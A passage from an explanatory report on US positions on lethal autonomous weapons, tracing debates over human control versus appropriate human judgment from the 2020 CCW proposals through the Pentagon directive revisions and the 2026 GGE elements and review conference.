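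Much of this resembles US proposals, such as reliable weapons, trained operators and clear procedures for switching functions off. But Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to require meaningful control and ban weapons that operate without it, whereas the United States offered good practices and left states to decide how much human involvement each weapon needs.

The case for that flexibility is reasonable. A rule that suits a weapon searching for targets in a city could make a ship's missile defences useless, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. A fixed requirement could also encourage empty compliance, such as operators pressing an approval button without thinking. These are strong arguments against requiring manual approval of every strike, but weaker ones against Human Rights Watch's version of control, which can also include limits set in advance.

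The main danger is that "appropriate" judgment may become nominal approval. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani discuss this in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), using reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation, and about 10% were reportedly wrong. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, including about 18 mistakes if the checks caught none.

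Lavender recommends targets but does not attack them, so it is not evidence of how an autonomous weapon performs. It does show that having a person approve every strike does not guarantee real judgment, which is also a problem for some versions of "human control". A reflexive approval would involve little judgment by the standard of the 2018 paper. But neither that paper nor the commentary sets a minimum time for a decision or limits how many targets one operator may handle, so it would be hard to show that a military had failed to meet that standard.

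Mako and Al-Thani suggest minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions. Such rules could vary by weapon and still make the meaning of "appropriate" more definite. However, the United States was still rejecting the term "human control" in March 2026.

### What has happened to the directive since 2020?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) took effect on 25 January 2023. It replaced the 2012 directive but kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news story, reports that it also kept the duty to use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it was "not a major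 policy change" and aimed partly to clarify the language.

The revision made some substantive changes. The old text required weapons to complete attacks within the intended time, and the new one adds the intended geographic area and other operational limits. The revision also requires the use of AI to follow the department's AI ethical principles, and it creates a working group to support the senior officials who review new systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, the deputy secretary of defense may waive that review for "urgent military need". A weapon must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

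On 5 June 2026, President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again by 3 September and to review it every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but does not specify whether the wording on human judgment should stay.

Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a rushed rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But reviewers also struggle to keep up with development. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that testing an AI model can take longer than developing its next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence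 companies so that they can review systems during development.

The 2023 directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, if they meet its requirements. A Pentagon official added some confusion by telling the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with software, which matches the US position under (b) and (i).

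The current directive excludes systems that are not themselves weapons, so another question is whether the revised one should cover software like Lavender. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, propose extending the definition to software that can select targets and direct weapons without further human intervention. That would bring more of the targeting process under review, but software that only recommends targets for a person to approve could still fall outside the definition.

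As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced an updated directive. Wood and Hamilton still treated the directive's senior-level review as ongoing on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, so they could learn of a new version before the public does.

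## What became of the US proposals?

The GGE adopted none of the 21 US proposals at its September 2020 session, which produced a chair's summary but no agreed recommendations. Russia, which had stayed away, later insisted that the meeting had "no official status", as Human Rights Watch reported. Similar ideas appeared in later texts, including a set of "elements" for a future instrument that the GGE agreed in September 2026.

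### The case for existing law

Before the 2020 session, Karklins summarized the written replies in a paper on their "commonalities". Bruun lists six points of agreement. States accepted that IHL applies to LAWS, that the guiding principles cover a weapon's whole life cycle and that the CCW is the right framework. They also saw a need for national measures, careful legal reviews, and more work on how much human involvement or control the law requires. The US commentary fits this list well, apart from the word "control", but the match is poor evidence that the commentary influenced the paper. Karklins may have finished the paper before reading the US views, since UNODA dates it 1 September, the same date as the US commentary. Reaching Critical Will dates it 15 September.

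In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement on policy options for the session, the US delegation argued that "form must follow function", meaning that the GGE should work out the substance before deciding whether to write a treaty, a declaration or something else. It said it was not persuaded a treaty was necessary, because existing IHL already provided a "robust and coherent framework" and new technology could make codified conclusions obsolete.

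These arguments are hard to reconcile, because arguing against a treaty was also premature if it was too early to choose one. In practice the slogan suited the United States, since there would be no treaty while the GGE was still discussing substance.

The worry that rules will become obsolete is reasonable for detailed technical rules, such as a maximum error rate, but weaker for general duties. The US case for existing law depends on old rules, such as distinction and proportionality, still working for weapons nobody imagined when states wrote the rules.

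Principles (j) and (k) supported the same position. Under (j), the US warned against stigmatizing the technology, which counted against a broad ban because such a ban might well discourage useful research. The US also preferred the CCW under (k), which kept the work in a forum where no treaty could emerge without US agreement.

Others were already looking for alternatives to the CCW. Human Rights Watch urged states to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW's 2021 review conference did not approve treaty talks. The day after the September session closed, Austria's foreign minister invited all states to a meeting in Vienna on autonomous weapons.

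### What other governments wanted

Supporters of a treaty thought the guiding principles were far from enough. Sri Lanka told the session they could not serve as the regulatory framework it wanted, and Algeria called them "not an end in themselves". The Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement proposed a binding instrument with both prohibitions and restrictions. China also favoured binding regulations and suggested the CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers as a model.

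Human Rights Watch found that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control". Not every state that supported control also supported a treaty. Bruun lists France as having suggested measures of control but opposed starting treaty negotiations.

The written commentaries divided along similar lines. Finland and France, like the United States, considered the principles ready for national use, but the Non-Aligned Movement thought they needed further work. Nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Chile and Germany, submitted a joint commentary that went further than the US one on human control. These states wanted to judge a weapon partly by whether people could supervise it, interrupt it and stop it from redefining its mission without human approval. The US commentary calls for clear ways to turn functions on and off, but does not require human approval of a changed mission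 for a weapon's use to be lawful.

Some of the nine also wanted binding rules. Austria called for early negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control, and Chile wanted to prohibit weapons that humans cannot control.

### Later versions of the US approach

The GGE did not agree on substantive recommendations in 2021, and the review conference that December did little more than extend its work. According to the United Nations (2022), the group met for ten days in 2022.

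In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Like the 2020 commentary, it combined statements of existing law with good practices on matters such as legal review, testing and training.

The GGE's next two reports contained some ideas related to the US proposals. In 2022 it agreed that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act involving LAWS, which is close to the first US conclusion under (b). But this is a general rule of international law, so the GGE could easily have included it without the US proposal. In 2023 it agreed that states should, as appropriate, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are closer to the ICRC's 2020 proposals than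 to the US conclusions under (a).

Also in 2023, the United States and several allies presented their approach as draft articles. The articles prohibited weapons that IHL already forbids, such as those designed to attack civilians, and listed measures to help militaries comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The format looked more like a treaty, but the aim was still to explain existing law.

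The United States also promoted good practices outside the CCW. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that covers military AI in general. The practices it lists include legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Such a declaration does not need consensus among CCW parties, so opponents cannot block it, but they can decline to join. The 2024 US submission to the UN Secretary-General also returned to themes from the commentary, such as early attention to targeting.

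### The elements agreed in 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the work. Delegations negotiated successive drafts, known as the rolling text, during 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

The dispute over "control" continued in March 2026, when the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. Both "good faith" and "care" had appeared in earlier US texts. The proposed phrase describes how a person should make a decision, but not whether the person can stop the weapon afterwards.

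The United States did not succeed in removing the word "control". The agreed phrase is "control and human judgment", where earlier drafts had "human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

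The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A week later, In den Bosch described the report's contents to a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Another United Nations transcript records that shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained how the group understood its description of LAWS, and Türkiye stated its reservations. The table uses these statements to compare five US proposals with the elements. "Altered" means the elements cover the same subject with different wording or force.

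| US proposal in 2020 | September 2026 elements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a), 1 and 3: distinguish a target or group that a person chose from targets the weapon selects | Paragraph 25 mentions a "specific group of targets", which the chair explained as one that personnel "have themselves determined" | Altered: the distinction now helps define LAWS |
| (c): weapons should carry out the intent of commanders and operators | Paragraph 36 refers to "control and human judgment" | Altered: "control" added |
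| (e): conduct legal reviews as a good practice | Paragraph 37, on legal reviews, uses "must" | Altered: stronger wording |
| (e), 6: reviewers should understand a weapon's "likely effects" in different settings | The chair described a requirement that people can understand "anticipated effects" in "different circumstances" | Altered: similar idea, not limited to reviewers |
| (b), 7: accidental harm to civilians is not a violation of IHL "as such" | The chair's outline mentions no such rule | Apparently absent |

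### Similar wording and US influence

The similarities in the table are weak evidence that the United States shaped the text. Legal review was already a guiding principle in 2018 and had been a treaty duty for many states long before that. Calls to understand a weapon's effects were also common. At the 2020 session, at least 12 states and the ICRC raised the need to understand how a system works.

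The phrase "specific group of targets" is more likely to have come from the United States. Directive 3000.09 uses "specific target groups" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, and the first US conclusion under (a) covers a chosen "target group". The chair's explanation also partly answers a question the commentary left open, which is what counts as a specific group. A particular enemy formation that personnel have identified counts, but a class of targets, such as all tanks in an area, does not if the weapon selects which ones to attack. However, the ICRC draws a similar line, so the United States was not the only possible source.

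Other parts of the text resemble other states' proposals. Human Rights Watch had asked the GGE to keep a draft point under which only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Türkiye's statement shows that paragraph 36 still dealt with mission parameters on the final day. This is closer to the nine-state commentary of 2020 than to anything in the US commentary.

The description of LAWS also departs from an earlier US view. In 2020 the United States agreed with Germany, Ireland and others that lethality should not be a defining characteristic, because it depends on how people use a system. Paragraph 25 nonetheless covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Because of the word "capable", a weapon can qualify even if it has never killed anyone and killing is not its main purpose.

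The new wording may also widen the scope of legal review. Aurel Sari discusses the change in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text covers weapons and technological components "operating together". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would probably have fallen outside the old wording, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that states might now have to review sensors and software that are not weapons merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. In den Bosch maintained that the change did not affect the meaning.

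### How much did states agree to?

Türkiye joined the consensus on the elements on the understanding that the word "must" only reflects each state's existing obligations. Like the United States, it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the elements describe customary law binding on everyone. It also denied that "control and human judgment" creates a new legal standard or requires constant human control. A state that read the text this way could accept it without changing its view of the law.

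The GGE asked the review conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same qualification that delegations had attached to the guiding principles in 2018.

Austria was disappointed and told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by a campaign monitoring project, found that Russia, the United States and South Korea had each spoken at least ten times by the last morning of the session. The count does not show whether they requested the deletions. In den Bosch said that the result was no single delegation's preferred outcome.

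The same project counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, ready to negotiate an instrument based on the elements. These states had endorsed drafts written before the final week's changes, so the count does not show how many were satisfied with the agreed version.

### The November review conference

On 4 November 2026, shortly before the conference, the United States submitted a working paper proposing that the GGE spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, the United States argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules more quickly, and would avoid a treaty that created separate rules for the countries that ratified it. It also argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that hampering "responsible innovation" would work against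 the CCW's humanitarian aims.

Much of this repeats arguments from the 2020 commentary, including the concern about obsolete rules and the warning under principle (j) about hampering technology. The argument about separate rules is new, but not very persuasive. Treaties bind only the states that join them, so the law of war already differs between countries. The United States relies on this when it says that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not bind it.

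The claim that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal has more support. The German parliament's research service also concluded, in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), that LAWS do not fundamentally violate international law, though it considered them a major challenge for IHL. New rules may still be needed, because states often restrict weapons that existing law would otherwise allow.

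The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to develop new rules within two years, according to the Reuters report *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026). The conference chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The agreement left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

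The United States therefore kept the work in the CCW and avoided a commitment to a treaty, but it did not get its five-year timetable or a decision that the instrument would be non-binding. Russia and Israel also opposed the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted, so the United States was not solely responsible for the compromise. Reuters emphasized Russia's role in weakening the outcome. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced some formal meetings to be canceled.

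Any party can still block a binding text in the CCW. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Such talks could produce a treaty without US agreement, but the treaty would not bind the United States unless it joined.
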